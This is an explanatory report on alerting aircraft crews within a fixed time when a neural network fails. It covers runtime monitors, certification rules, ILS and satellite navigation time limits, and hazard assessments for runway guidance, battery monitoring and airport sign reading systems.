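# Alerting pilots to neural network failures within a fixed time

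## What happens between a network failure and a pilot's recovery

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Engineers train it by running it on thousands of examples whose answers they know and adjusting the values until its outputs come close to those answers. Developers want neural networks in aircraft mostly to read camera images during landing, taxiing and takeoff, because nobody has managed to write rules by hand for recognising a runway in a picture. Once an aircraft function depends on a network, someone has to decide how the crew will learn that the network has failed, and how soon. One option is a fixed time limit, which requires that the crew receive an alert within N seconds of the failure.

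Camera-based runway guidance is a good example of a function where a network failure matters. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. A camera photographs the runway ahead, and a neural network estimates the pixel position of each of the four runway corners and how uncertain each estimate is. The corners' real locations are known from surveys, so the aircraft's position and attitude can be estimated from those pixel positions. The network processed 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. On images already cropped to the runway, its corner estimates were off by less than a pixel on average. An autopilot could use the calculated position and attitude to steer, or a display could show them to the pilot.

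### Three kinds of network failure

A network failure is any behaviour of the network that can contribute to a failure of the aircraft function it serves. The definition is deliberately wide so that it covers an occasional wrong answer to an input the network has never seen. Such answers are normal for a network, so a definition limited to malfunctions would leave them out. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) include them for this reason in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

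The simplest failure is that the system outputs no position. This happens when the camera loses power, the processor crashes, or a filter in front of the network rejects the image as too unlike the training data. A timer that runs out when no new output arrives is enough to detect it.

In other cases the network outputs a wrong position and a runtime monitor catches it. This component checks the network's inputs or outputs in flight and declares a failure. In an example from Valentin and colleagues, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. Their monitor finds the aircraft position that best fits the network's marks for the four runway corners, calculates where the real corners would appear from there, and measures the gap between those points and the marks. No aircraft position could account for both a correct near end and a misplaced far end, so the gap was larger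 than the stated uncertainties allowed and the monitor rejected the image. The pilot then loses guidance, much as when the network goes silent, but the aircraft may have been following a false position until the monitor acted.

Some wrong output goes undetected. The geometric check depends on the marks contradicting one another, and Valentin and colleagues point out that it weakens as the errors at the four corners become correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the marks can form a consistent view of the runway from the wrong position. The gap then shrinks to zero, and the crew receives no alert. The remaining protection comes from other instruments and, if visibility allows, from a pilot looking out of the window.

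Such misses are common in published experiments. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small runway detector and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images. The detector made errors on about 20% of the images, and three monitors working in series rejected just under half of those errors. The share that got past the monitors is more worrying than the 20% error rate, which should not be read as a forecast for a certified product because the detector was a compact off-the-shelf design, the accuracy standard was strict, and some test views lay outside the approach path for which the detector was meant.

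### Why a network can be wrong when nothing has broken

Avionics computers test themselves by comparing memory with stored checksums, monitoring supply voltages and running calculations with known results. These tests find broken hardware and corrupted software. A neural network that misreads a runway can still pass all of them, because the computer is running the trained network correctly and the error comes from the network itself.

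With conventional software, an engineer can trace a wrong output to a line of code, and that line to a requirement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that this is not possible with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from data and no engineer specified it. Assurance therefore often consists only of testing the network on images that the developers kept back from training. Developers can use the results to estimate how often the network will err on similar images, but not to predict which image it will get wrong next.

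*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that a network frozen after training, so that it stops learning in service, is deterministic. It always gives the same answer for the same image, even when that answer is wrong, so repeating the calculation can't catch an error. A second computer running the same network on the same image can't catch it either, because it will make the same error.

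If the network is deterministic, it may seem odd to speak of its probability of failure at all. Pai's solution is to put the chance into the inputs. Let e(x) equal 1 for every input x that the network gets wrong and 0 for every other input, and let P(x) be the probability of meeting x in service. Then, adding over all possible inputs,

probability of failure = Σ e(x) · P(x)

The network's failure rate depends on how often it encounters images in flight that it gets wrong, and nobody has a list of those images. It can fail this way without any part wearing out or breaking.

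Some inputs in the set are out-of-distribution, meaning they are so unlike the training data that the network's test results are no longer evidence that its output is reliable. Fog is an obvious example for a network trained on clear days. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network can give badly wrong outputs with high confidence on unfamiliar images, so its own uncertainty estimate offers little protection.

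Networks can also fail on images that seem familiar. Dario and colleagues tried several monitors, including one that rejected views from outside the intended approach path and another that rejected images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was unusual for the training set. Images that passed both of these checks but on which the runway detector still made errors made up nearly 13% of the whole test set. Networks also often read unfamiliar images correctly, so a monitor that treats every unfamiliar image as a failure will raise many false alarms.

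### The chain from failure to recovery

Suppose an autopilot is flying an approach on guidance from such a network while a pilot supervises. The failure begins with the first output that is missing or wrong enough to matter. That moment is well defined when a processor crashes. In thickening fog, however, the computed position may drift away from the true one over many seconds, so whoever writes the requirement has to specify how large the error must be before the time limit starts.

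Next, a monitor has to detect the failure. It cannot check the output until the network has finished processing the image. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, a case study of a network that reads airport signs, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel set arbitrary limits of 100 milliseconds for the network and 500 for the system around it. The rest of the delay depends on the failure. An error of 184 metres at one end of the runway stands out in a single image, but a slow drift can stay within the monitor's tolerance for a long time.

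A fault detected in a single image is rarely enough reason to alert the crew. A network that treats each image separately, as the sign reader does, can be wrong on one frame and right on the next, and monitors also make mistakes. Designers therefore add a confirmation count, the number of consecutive processing cycles for which a fault must persist before the monitor declares a failure. In the example by Paul and colleagues, three redundant channels must disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. At an illustrative rate of ten cycles a second, confirmation takes one second, and a single cycle of agreement during that time would restart the count.

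The count reduces nuisance alerts, which are alerts that a crew receives when nothing is wrong or when they need not act. Without such a filter, crews could receive an intolerable number of them. When Dario and colleagues ran all three monitors, the monitors rejected 31% of the test images even though the detector had read them correctly.

After the monitor declares a failure, the cockpit presents an alert. An annunciation is any cockpit signal that tells the crew about a condition, whether by light, text, sound or touch. An alert is an annunciation meant to draw the crew's attention to a condition they must know about. Alerts are classed, from most to least urgent, as warnings, cautions or advisories. Annunciation time runs from the start of the failure until the alert is presented, so it includes detection, confirmation and any display delay.

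Once the alert starts, the pilot has to notice it, perhaps in the middle of a radio call. The pilot then has to work out which function has failed and whether the autopilot is still steering by it before acting. Pilot response time runs from the alert to the first correct control action, so a pilot who takes the controls after one second but turns the wrong way has not yet responded.

Takeover includes more than this first action: the pilot assumes a task that the automation was doing, and the quality of the control matters as well as the speed. Engineers call whatever performs the function after the monitor has declared the network failed a fallback. The fallback can be the pilot, a simpler system or a redundant channel. If it is one of the latter two and does not depend on the same bad input, the crew may have much longer to react.

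Last, the aircraft has to respond. Engines need time to build thrust and a heavy aircraft needs time to change direction, so it keeps sinking or drifting for a while after the pilot makes the right correction.

### What a limit of N seconds covers

For the recovery to succeed, the delays must fit into the time there is:

annunciation time + pilot response time + aircraft recovery time ≤ available time

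In this sum, available time runs from the start of the failure to the physical limit beyond which the aircraft cannot be recovered, such as the moment a wheel leaves the runway. If it ended instead at the last moment when a control input would still help, it would already allow for the aircraft's response, and adding that response on the left would count it twice.

A rule that the crew must be alerted within N seconds limits only the annunciation time in the inequality. The pilot may then take two seconds or twenty to respond, so a system can always meet its limit and still hand over an aircraft that can no longer be recovered.

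Even the annunciation time is controlled only if the limit is measured from the failure itself. "Within N seconds of the failure" covers all the time up to the alert. The similar phrase "within N seconds of detection" leaves out the time before the monitor reacts, which may be the longest part for a slow drift. A failure that no monitor ever detects breaches only the first limit, and because no alert appears, the breach may go unnoticed during the flight.

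Designers have less control over the other terms. They can shorten the pilot's response time with a better alert, but they cannot specify it as they would a processor, so they have to assume a value and defend it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe, puts new emphasis on this step because Congress had told the agency to stress clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them.

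A pilot has far more time to recover from the same position error three nautical miles from the runway than just short of it, so N has to be set for the worst moment at which the function is in use. Pai describes a related calculation for a network that must detect no-entry signs during taxiing. The aircraft's speed, its braking, the sighting distance and a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds determine how long the network has to raise the alert.

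The amount of proof a regulator will want for all this depends on what the failure could do. Safety engineers call the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and its occupants a failure condition, and class it as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class sets a component's design assurance level, which is how rigorously it must be developed. The level is D for minor effects, C for major, B for hazardous and A for catastrophic. A network's level depends on its use. Dmitriev and colleagues put the same sign reader at D when it reads signs aloud to a pilot, at C when it can also apply the brakes and the pilot can override it, and at B or A when an aircraft with no pilot uses it to steer.

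## What the rules require, and where fixed time limits already exist

The certification rules for airliners require the crew to be informed of dangerous system failures, but they give no value for N. The US rule, 14 CFR 25.1309(c), is part of the federal airworthiness standards for transport category aeroplanes, which include airliners. It requires the aeroplane and its systems to give the crew information about unsafe system operating conditions "to enable them to take appropriate corrective action in a timely manner". Displays and controls must also minimise crew errors that could create further hazards. The section applies to any equipment installed on the aeroplane, so it already covers a neural network that guides an approach.

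The FAA (2024) added the words "in a timely manner" to its first proposal after Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian authorities requested them, partly to bring the American rule closer to the European one. The Canadians also objected to draft wording that required "the applicant" to provide the information, because a manufacturer might read that as permission to supply a document or a training course. The FAA agreed and required the aeroplane and its systems to provide it. A note in the flight manual that the network performs poorly in fog would therefore not be enough.

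The older text, which the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) included in a collection of human-factors requirements, required "warning information". The current text requires only "information", which can take forms other than a warning.

The European counterpart is CS 25.1309(c), in the certification specifications of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It also covers unsafe operating conditions and crew error. CS 25.1302, which appears with its guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, requires that crews can use controls and information in a way consistent with the urgency of their tasks. It also requires equipment to let the crew intervene and to behave predictably, which is a demanding standard for a neural network because nobody can foresee its next error.

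For small aeroplanes, the American rule is 14 CFR 23.2605(c), reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 23.2605*. It requires information about an unsafe condition to reach the crew member responsible for correcting it "in a timely manner" and to be clear enough to avoid likely errors. It doesn't set a limit in seconds either.

The FAA describes 25.1309 as a performance-based rule, which means it sets the required result and leaves the design to the manufacturer. A single time limit would make little sense in a rule that covers everything from fuel pumps to flight controls. Even the separate rule on alerts, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), defines a warning by the need for "immediate" awareness and response without giving a time. As a result, nobody can test a system against "timely" until someone sets a time limit for that system.

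Regulators sometimes specify how severe a problem must be before the crew has to be alerted. Under 25.302, a rule in the same 2024 package, the crew must receive an indication if a system failure leaves the structure with a safety factor below 1.25, but the rule sets no time limit for that indication.

### How the FAA's guidance interprets "timely"

The FAA's guidance on the rule, AC 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way to comply, but manufacturers may propose another. It defines an unsafe system operating condition as one that would significantly contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition if the crew did not detect it and respond properly. To classify a failure, the manufacturer considers what happens if the crew acts, does nothing or acts late. A failure that is harmless when the crew responds promptly may still qualify if a slow response would be disastrous.

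The guidance also requires the warning to come while the aircraft and crew are still capable of preventing the catastrophe. This amounts to the inequality in the previous section without the numbers. A manufacturer can find N by working backwards from the last moment when recovery is possible, provided it can justify its figure for the pilot's response time.

An alert is not always necessary, because the aircraft's own behaviour can give the pilot the required information. One example is buffeting, the shaking a pilot feels as a wing approaches a stall. A wrong runway position produces no comparable cue, since an autopilot following it may fly smoothly towards the wrong place.

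When a safety case depends on the crew, the manufacturer has to check that the sensors and logic will always detect the situation, whatever the cause, phase of flight or environment. It also has to check that the crew will recognise the indication and can reasonably be expected to complete the required action in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists review these points, and complicated cases may need a simulator or flight test. If the crew may not respond in time, the manufacturer has to work out which tasks or systems to change.

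"Always detect" is the hard part to meet for a neural network. It is a reasonable requirement for a pump whose outlet pressure falls when it fails, but a network's error may produce no such sign. Dario and colleagues' monitors, for example, missed some errors.

The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, its guidance says the safety analysis may assume that the crew's corrective action succeeds if specialists judge that the crew will recognise the indication and that the workload is not excessive. The analysis therefore does not distinguish between a pilot who would probably respond in time and one who almost certainly would, so it depends heavily on the assumed response time. If a critical assumption cannot be validated, the FAA wants extra conservatism in the analysis or the design, or a demonstration that the conclusion holds despite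 the uncertainty.

Reliability requirements apply to the alerting system too. If a failure would be catastrophic without an alert, the combination of that failure and a missing alert must be extremely improbable, a term to which the FAA attaches a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Suppose, as an illustration, that a network produces a dangerous output once in 100,000 flight hours. The monitor could then miss no more than one in 10,000 of those outputs:

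10⁻⁵ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The multiplication is valid only if 10⁻⁴ is the monitor's miss rate on the outputs that the network gets wrong. A miss rate measured on ordinary faults can't be used instead, because the same unusual image may cause both the network and its monitor to fail. Loss of the alerting function is also a separate failure condition, which the manufacturer must classify as major unless it can justify a different classification.

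Rule 25.1309 comes closest to a time limit in its treatment of latent failures, which are failures that nothing detects or announces when they occur. One example is a monitor that stops working while the network is still giving good answers, because the crew would not notice until they needed the monitor. If a latent failure could combine with another failure to produce a hazardous or catastrophic result, the manufacturer must eliminate it as far as practical or minimise how long it stays hidden.

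One acceptable method is to show that the failure cannot remain hidden for more than one flight. Another is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1/1000. For example, if a monitor fails silently once in 100,000 hours, checking it every 100 hours would just meet this limit. These limits are expressed in hours and flights because they concern dormant equipment, and they do not shorten the delay between a network misreading the runway and the pilot being alerted.

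For flight controls, 25.671(f) also requires appropriate crew alerting whenever the aeroplane enters a flight control mode that significantly changes or degrades its normal handling. If a network's failure caused the flight controls to revert to such a mode, the manufacturer would have to provide an alert for the reversion as well. This rule, too, sets no time limit in seconds.

### Fixed limits in satellite navigation and instrument landing

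Some transport rules set times for the human response, such as the pilot delays assumed in autopilot certification and the ten-second rule for automated cars. The best precedents for limiting how long the machine takes to give an alert are in radio navigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the standards for navigation aids in Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation.

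For satellite navigation, Annex 10 uses time-to-alert, the longest permitted time between the navigation system going out of tolerance and the equipment giving the alert. This is the annunciation time defined earlier. The alert limit sets the tolerance and is the largest position error allowed without an alert.

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time-to-alert |
|---|---|---|---|
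| En route | 3.7 km, or 7.4 km over oceans | none | 5 minutes |
| Terminal area | 1.85 km | none | 15 seconds |
| Non-precision approach | 556 m | none | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type I | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type II | 40 m | 20 m | 6 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 35 to 10 m | 6 seconds |

The instrument landing system (ILS) is older and uses two transmitters on the ground. The localiser guides the aircraft left and right, and the glide path transmitter guides it up and down. Annex 10 limits how long each may transmit a signal outside its tolerances. The limit depends on the category of approach, which reflects how low the aircraft may descend before the pilot must see the runway or abandon the landing. This decision height is at least 60 metres in Category I and at least 30 metres in Category II, while Category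 III has a lower one or none.

| ILS category | Localiser | Glide path |
|---|---|---|
| I | 10 seconds | 6 seconds |
| II | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| III | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |

The time limits get shorter nearer the ground because the aircraft has less height in which to correct an error. In an illustrative approach at 140 knots on a three-degree slope, the aircraft sinks about 3.8 metres every second, so it is 16 seconds from the ground at a height of 60 metres and 8 seconds from it at 30. Ten seconds of false guidance would take up most of the time left at 60 metres and more than all of it at 30. In two seconds, the aircraft would sink about 7.5 metres. An aircraft cruising at 450 knots covers nearly 70 kilometres in five minutes, but it has thousands of metres beneath it and controllers normally keep other traffic well clear.

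The tolerated error also shrinks, because a smaller error matters sooner close to the ground. A Category I localiser's course line may shift by up to 10.5 metres at the runway threshold before the monitor must act, while a Category III localiser's may shift by only 6 metres.

Visibility is the other reason. A pilot on a Category I approach must see the runway by a height of 60 metres and can compare it with the instruments. In Category III, the autopilot may bring the aircraft almost to the runway before the pilot sees anything, so there may be no independent check on a false signal. With camera guidance, the fog that causes a network error can also hide the runway from the pilot who is supposed to catch it.

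The ILS limit covers the total period of faulty radiation, including any gaps in which the transmitter radiates nothing. When the monitor detects a fault, the equipment may switch to a standby transmitter, which could also be faulty. Without the word "total", each changeover could restart the time limit. A neural network that alternates between wrong and right answers creates the same problem, especially if every good frame resets the confirmation count. A limit on accumulated bad guidance would prevent this.

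Time-to-alert runs until the navigation equipment gives its alert, but the ILS limit runs only until the faulty transmission ends. The receiver on the aircraft still has to detect the missing signal and remove the guidance or show a flag. Applying Category III's two-second limit to a cockpit alert would therefore be stricter than the original rule, because the two seconds would also have to cover the cockpit equipment.

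ICAO could set these numbers because engineers can measure the failure against an independent reference. An ILS monitor samples the transmitted signal at known points. Satellite augmentation systems, which correct satellite signals and check them for faults, use ground stations at surveyed positions. The difference between a station's surveyed position and the position calculated from the satellite signals gives the size of the error. A neural network that processes camera images on an aircraft usually has no such reference. Valentin and colleagues' geometric check tests whether the four runway corners are consistent with one another, which is useful but cannot prove that the resulting position is right.

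Annex 10 also attaches a probability to the satellite limits. For a Category I approach, the risk of an error beyond the alert limit without a timely alert must not exceed 2 in 10 million per approach. The requirement therefore sets the size of the error and how often the alert may be late or missing, as well as the number of seconds. A six-second limit alone would let a manufacturer dispute the other two.

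An aircraft guided by a camera system instead of ILS on the same approach would have just as little height in which to recover from a failure. The ILS time limits are therefore a sensible starting point for such a system, though the final limit would depend on what took over after the alert. They are much less relevant to a network that reads taxiway signs.

### What the AI proposals add

No aviation authority appears to have set a fixed time limit for alerting the crew that a neural network has failed. The work on AI has so far focused on how developers should build and test networks and what users should be able to understand about them.

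EASA has gone furthest, publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The consultation was meant to last three months (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025) but closed in March 2026. The proposal concerns AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-neutral and lists transparency and human oversight among their subjects.

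The legal basis is the European Union's AI Act. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 14 of that section requires that the people overseeing such a system can monitor its operation, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and intervene or stop it. This supports a duty to report degraded output. The article sets no time limit, and its drafters had to cover systems as different as recruitment software and aircraft.

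EASA expects its proposed material to maintain the current level of safety. A reviewer could use that aim to press for numbers, arguing that if a network takes over a job from equipment that must stop misleading the crew within two seconds, the applicant should have to explain why a network that takes longer is just as safe.

The proposal is the first of two stages. EASA's rulemaking plan lists all related certification specifications among the texts it intends to amend, so CS-25 may change. Until it does, the general duty in CS 25.1309(c) applies to a neural network on a large aeroplane.

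EASA's concept papers, guidance that the agency publishes ahead of formal rules, are more specific about what the user should learn. Its earlier paper covers Level 1 and 2 machine learning, meaning assistance and human-AI teaming. Under that paper's objectives, the system should monitor its inputs and tell the user when they fall outside the operational design domain, the conditions for which the developers designed and tested the network. Another objective closely follows 25.1309(c) and is equally vague: users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions of the AI system so that they can take corrective action in a timely manner.

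A network can be right outside its operational design domain and wrong inside it, so a requirement that covers both departures from the domain and wrong answers must specify separately when the time limit starts for each. For departures, the domain also needs a boundary precise enough to tell when the aircraft crosses it.

That work is still unfinished. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA relies on the operational design domain but gives developers no further guidance on defining it. The paper proposes a table-based language for doing so. For example, an entry might set a minimum visibility of 1,500 metres. The time limit for alerting the pilots could then start when visibility falls below that value, if the aircraft can measure it.

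EASA published a further concept paper in June 2026. Its slides from November 2025 show the agency reorganising its earlier objectives and moving over-reliance on AI to a separate part on human factors. Over-reliance matters for alert times because a pilot who trusts the network too much may take longer to believe that it has failed. In a 2026 paper for ICAO, EASA accepts that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A prompt alert to someone who cannot realistically take over would not meet the agency's description of a human-centred approach.

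The FAA has moved more cautiously. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out the agency's future work and imposes no alerting requirement on manufacturers. It favours starting with low-risk uses and separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. The distinction matters for a time limit because the alerting delay measured before approval might no longer apply to a network that keeps learning.

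The FAA's later *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) proposes four categories of automation and uses them to group the requirements for the automation and the pilot on each task. These categories could become a useful basis for setting alert times, because the acceptable delay depends on who is doing the task when the network fails. For example, a pilot who is steering by hand needs a different warning from one who has been watching an autopilot for twenty minutes.

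The remaining document is an industry standard with two names, SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards that aviation authorities accept, have been developing it jointly for aeronautical products that contain machine learning. It was circulating as a draft in 2025. This process standard covers how a developer specifies, trains and verifies a network and what evidence the developer keeps. Such a standard can require a developer to show that a monitor meets its time limit, but the limit itself has to come from the safety assessment of the aircraft function. The limit would be very different for a network that reads taxiway signs than for one that guides a landing.

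## Deciding which failures the crew must be told about

The safety assessment of an aircraft function usually begins with a functional hazard assessment, a table in which engineers list what the system does for the aircraft, how each function could fail and how much harm would follow. The crew needs an alert wherever the table shows that telling them would reduce the harm, so the table should also include the reason for any time limit on that alert.

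### From a hazard table to an alert

Paul and colleagues used this method for their runway alignment system, following ARP 4761, SAE International's guideline on safety assessment. The engineers start with the system's functions and consider its parts later. They write "provide lateral steering" rather than "run the neural network" because losing steering guidance has the same effect on the aircraft whether the network, the camera or a cable has failed. They consider both partial and total failures, and include functions the system provides to other systems or receives from them.

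Each function gets at least two rows, one for its loss and one for an undetected malfunction. Wrong guidance is usually more dangerous than missing guidance because the autopilot follows it, and a single row for both would hide this difference.

The method also mentions detected malfunctions, but the worksheet has no row type for them. An engineer might enter one as a loss, since a monitor that detects a wrong position will normally remove it. That would leave out the time before the monitor acted, when the aircraft was already following a false position. A limit on alerting time exists to control that interval, so the interval deserves a row.

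Severity also depends on when the failure happens. The worksheet divides a flight into eight phases, from standing at the gate to landing, and a failure gets a new row for each phase where its class changes. The engineers must also consider whether the failure "may be annunciated or unannunciated" and what the crew could do about it. A simple way is to classify every failure twice, once assuming the crew gets no alert and once assuming they get one immediately.

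The table below classifies failures for an autopilot that follows camera guidance in poor visibility while a pilot supervises. The classes are illustrative, and a safety team would have to justify each one.

| Flight phase | Failure | Crew not told | Crew told at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | No position or wrong position | No safety effect | No safety effect |
| Approach, 300 m above the ground | No position | Hazardous | Minor |
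| Approach, 300 m above the ground | Wrong position | Catastrophic | Minor |
| Landing, just after touchdown | No position | Catastrophic | Hazardous |
| Landing, just after touchdown | Wrong position | Catastrophic | Hazardous |

If the guidance fails in cruise, a maintenance record is enough because nothing is using it. At 300 metres, an alert is very valuable because the pilot can climb away and try again. Just after touchdown, an alert still helps, but the aircraft is moving fast and the pilot can barely see the runway edges, so the remaining risk may be too high. If it is, the design needs a fallback that can steer without waiting for the pilot.

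The last column is based on an immediate alert, which no system can give. A longer delay leaves the pilot less room to recover, and eventually the alert comes too late to improve the class at all. The time limit is the longest delay at which the better class still holds. Each limit applies to one failure in one phase, so a network may need several.

For each failure, engineers should first fill in the "not told" column, which gives the severity if the crew gets no alert. If they enter only the severity with an alert, a wrong position on approach is listed as minor, and somebody could later weaken the alert without realising what it was preventing. A manufacturer that claims the less severe class also has to show that the monitor and the alert are reliable enough to justify it.

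A conventional assessment can easily end without an alert requirement. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies the traditional process to machine learning. It combines the hazard assessment with a fault tree, which traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Together, they give the network a design assurance level and a probability of failure. The developer then follows the software process for that level and calculates the probability. A developer could do both without considering who will find out when the network fails.

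### A battery monitor that mainly serves maintenance

A flight data recorder should keep running if the aircraft loses electrical power, because investigators need its data after an accident. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) designed a backup supply that powers the recorder for ten minutes. Two neural networks monitor its battery. One estimates the remaining charge, and the supply recharges the battery when the estimate falls to 30%. The other estimates the battery's capacity relative to a new one, and the monitor signals that maintenance is needed when the estimate drops below 70%.

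The hazard assessment lists two failures, loss of backup power and backup power supplied when it isn't needed. Both could stop the recorder from storing data, but neither affects the flight. The applicable FAA equipment standard classifies them as minor, so the design assurance level is D in every flight phase.

Telling the pilots in flight would not change the class. A pilot who learned during cruise that the recorder's backup battery was weak could do nothing about it, so a cockpit alert would be a nuisance alert. The information is useful before departure, when a mechanic can still replace the battery, so the design includes a "Maintenance Required" signal. The study also envisions crews using the battery estimates when preparing for a flight.

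Three of the monitor's requirements state that it must "indicate a failure" if it receives a voltage outside 0 to 40 volts, a temperature outside −15 to 55 °C or a current outside 0 to 3 amps. None of them sets a time limit or specifies who should receive the indication. The published requirements define only two outputs, the maintenance signal and a command to charge the battery, so it is also unclear how the monitor would send the failure indication.

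The supply as a whole has a "No Fault" signal that could carry this information. However, under the requirement headed "No Fault Discrete Behavior", the supply must set a different signal, "RIPS Active", which another requirement already uses to show that the battery is powering the recorder. This looks like a copying error. As the requirements are written, none of them defines when "No Fault" should be on.

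Paul and colleagues gave times for the functions that needed them. Backup power must last ten minutes, with a tolerance of one minute, and a recharge may take no more than 15 minutes. They set no time limit for the failure indication, but this does little harm in this system because batteries age slowly and nobody has to act within seconds.

A bigger weakness is the choice of a range check as the trigger, because it catches a broken sensor but not a bad estimate that a network makes from plausible readings. Voltage, temperature and current can each be within range while their combination is unlike anything in the training data. To partly cover this gap, the monitor must also call for maintenance if the measured voltage falls below 17 volts, whatever the networks estimate.

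A similar monitor would need a new hazard assessment if it were used with a battery that drives the aircraft. In their later work on runway alignment, Paul and colleagues considered a monitor that switches a hybrid aircraft from electric to fuel-based propulsion when the battery is failing. A wrong estimate could then contribute to a loss of thrust, and a requirement to "indicate a failure" without a deadline would no longer be acceptable.

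### A sign reader whose silence is ambiguous

The need for an alert can change while the network stays the same, as with the airport sign reader by Dmitriev and colleagues. Its simplest version emits a sound and reads each sign aloud. If it stops working, the pilot can still see the signs and remains in full control of the aircraft, so a prompt failure alert would add little.

The safety-monitor version looks for important signs such as "do not enter". When the aircraft is moving within a certain speed range, the system alerts the cockpit, then brakes if the pilot does not react. It works only during taxiing.

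This version creates a problem that the simpler one largely avoids. The system is silent both when there is no prohibited entrance ahead and when the camera has failed. A pilot who relies on it may take silence to mean that the way is clear. The crew therefore needs to know when the system has stopped working, even if no dangerous sign is in view.

The autonomous version may have no pilot to alert. Its failure signal has to go to the control software, which could stop the aircraft, or to a remote operator if there is one. A time limit on a cockpit alert would be pointless, so the designer would have to limit the time before the control software reacts.

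Dmitriev and colleagues published eight requirements for the system and seven for the network. These cover, for example, the types of sign, a recognition distance of 75 metres, a camera rate of at least ten images a second and a precision of at least 95%. The level C design in *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, adds eight requirements for the architecture. None of these 23 requirements makes the system tell the crew that a network has failed, so none sets a time limit for doing so.

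The 500-millisecond limit in the list applies to detecting a sign, not to reporting a failure. A system could detect every readable sign within that time and still give no alert when its camera stops working. The published system requirements are only a selection and omit those specific to each version, so a full specification could well include a failure alert.

The level C design does have a good way to find some failures. A safety monitor compares the outputs of two networks with different architectures, which different people trained on images from different flight simulators. If the networks classify the sign differently, or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little, the monitor must "inhibit the system outputs", which it does by marking the output as invalid.

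Marking the output invalid protects the pilot from a wrong reading but doesn't tell the pilot that the reading is missing. The requirement would be more useful if an invalid output also led to a cockpit message that sign monitoring was unavailable. However, the message should not appear for every rejected image. Dmitriev and colleagues set the overlap threshold so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. For example, a monitor that rejected 5% of images at ten images a second would reject one every two seconds on average. The requirement has to distinguish these brief gaps from a real loss of the function.

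The comparison also fails when both networks miss the same sign, because their answers match and the monitor doesn't reject them. Using different designs and training images makes this less likely, but both networks may still miss a sign hidden behind snow.

The system requirements specify that the sign reader operates in clear visibility, but the level C datasets must include rain, snow and fog. It is therefore unclear whether fog should trigger a message that the system is outside its permitted conditions. Someone would have to decide this before setting a time limit for the message.

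### A runway system that announces disagreement after ten cycles

The runway alignment system is the most demanding of the three examples and the only one whose published requirements include announcing that its position data has failed. After touchdown, it helps align the aircraft's nose with the centre of the runway. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each feed a separate network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

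Paul and colleagues list two system-level failures: loss of steering guidance and incorrect steering guidance. They place both in the landing phase and classify them as catastrophic, which leads to level A. They do the same for loss of data from all three channels and for dangerously misleading data from the combined set.

Their table doesn't show whether an alert would change the class, although the method requires engineers to consider it. The version of the system in which a human can override the autopilot has the same classification as the version with no human supervision. This is a cautious choice for researchers who wanted a level A example, but it leaves out the step that would justify an alert. A prompt warning might make the loss of guidance less severe if a pilot is ready to steer, but it would make no difference if nobody is there to respond.

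Also, the table assesses failures only during landing, but one requirement is for the system to calculate the aircraft's angle to the runway during both approach and landing. Failures during approach would need separate rows because the pilot has other options then, including abandoning the landing.

A network cannot detect all its own errors because it has only its training to check an answer against. Paul and colleagues therefore require the flight management system, which can compare three channels, to "announce a lateral position determination failure" when "all three lateral correction inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles". They present redundancy as a simple example and note that there are other ways to catch such errors.

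This works well as an example of where to put a safety requirement, but it has several gaps as an alerting requirement. The most obvious is that it doesn't define how long a cycle lasts. The only rate in the study is the one image per second at which camera images were collected in a flight simulator, and nothing suggests that the real system would run at that speed. Two manufacturers could therefore both wait ten cycles and alert the crew at very different times.

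The word "disagree" also needs a definition. Three networks that estimate a distance in metres will almost never produce identical numbers, so without a tolerance they would disagree nearly all the time. The sign reader's requirement is better because it includes a "specified tolerance", though the value is left to be set later. The runway requirement should also specify whether a difference in position alone is enough, or whether the angles must differ too.

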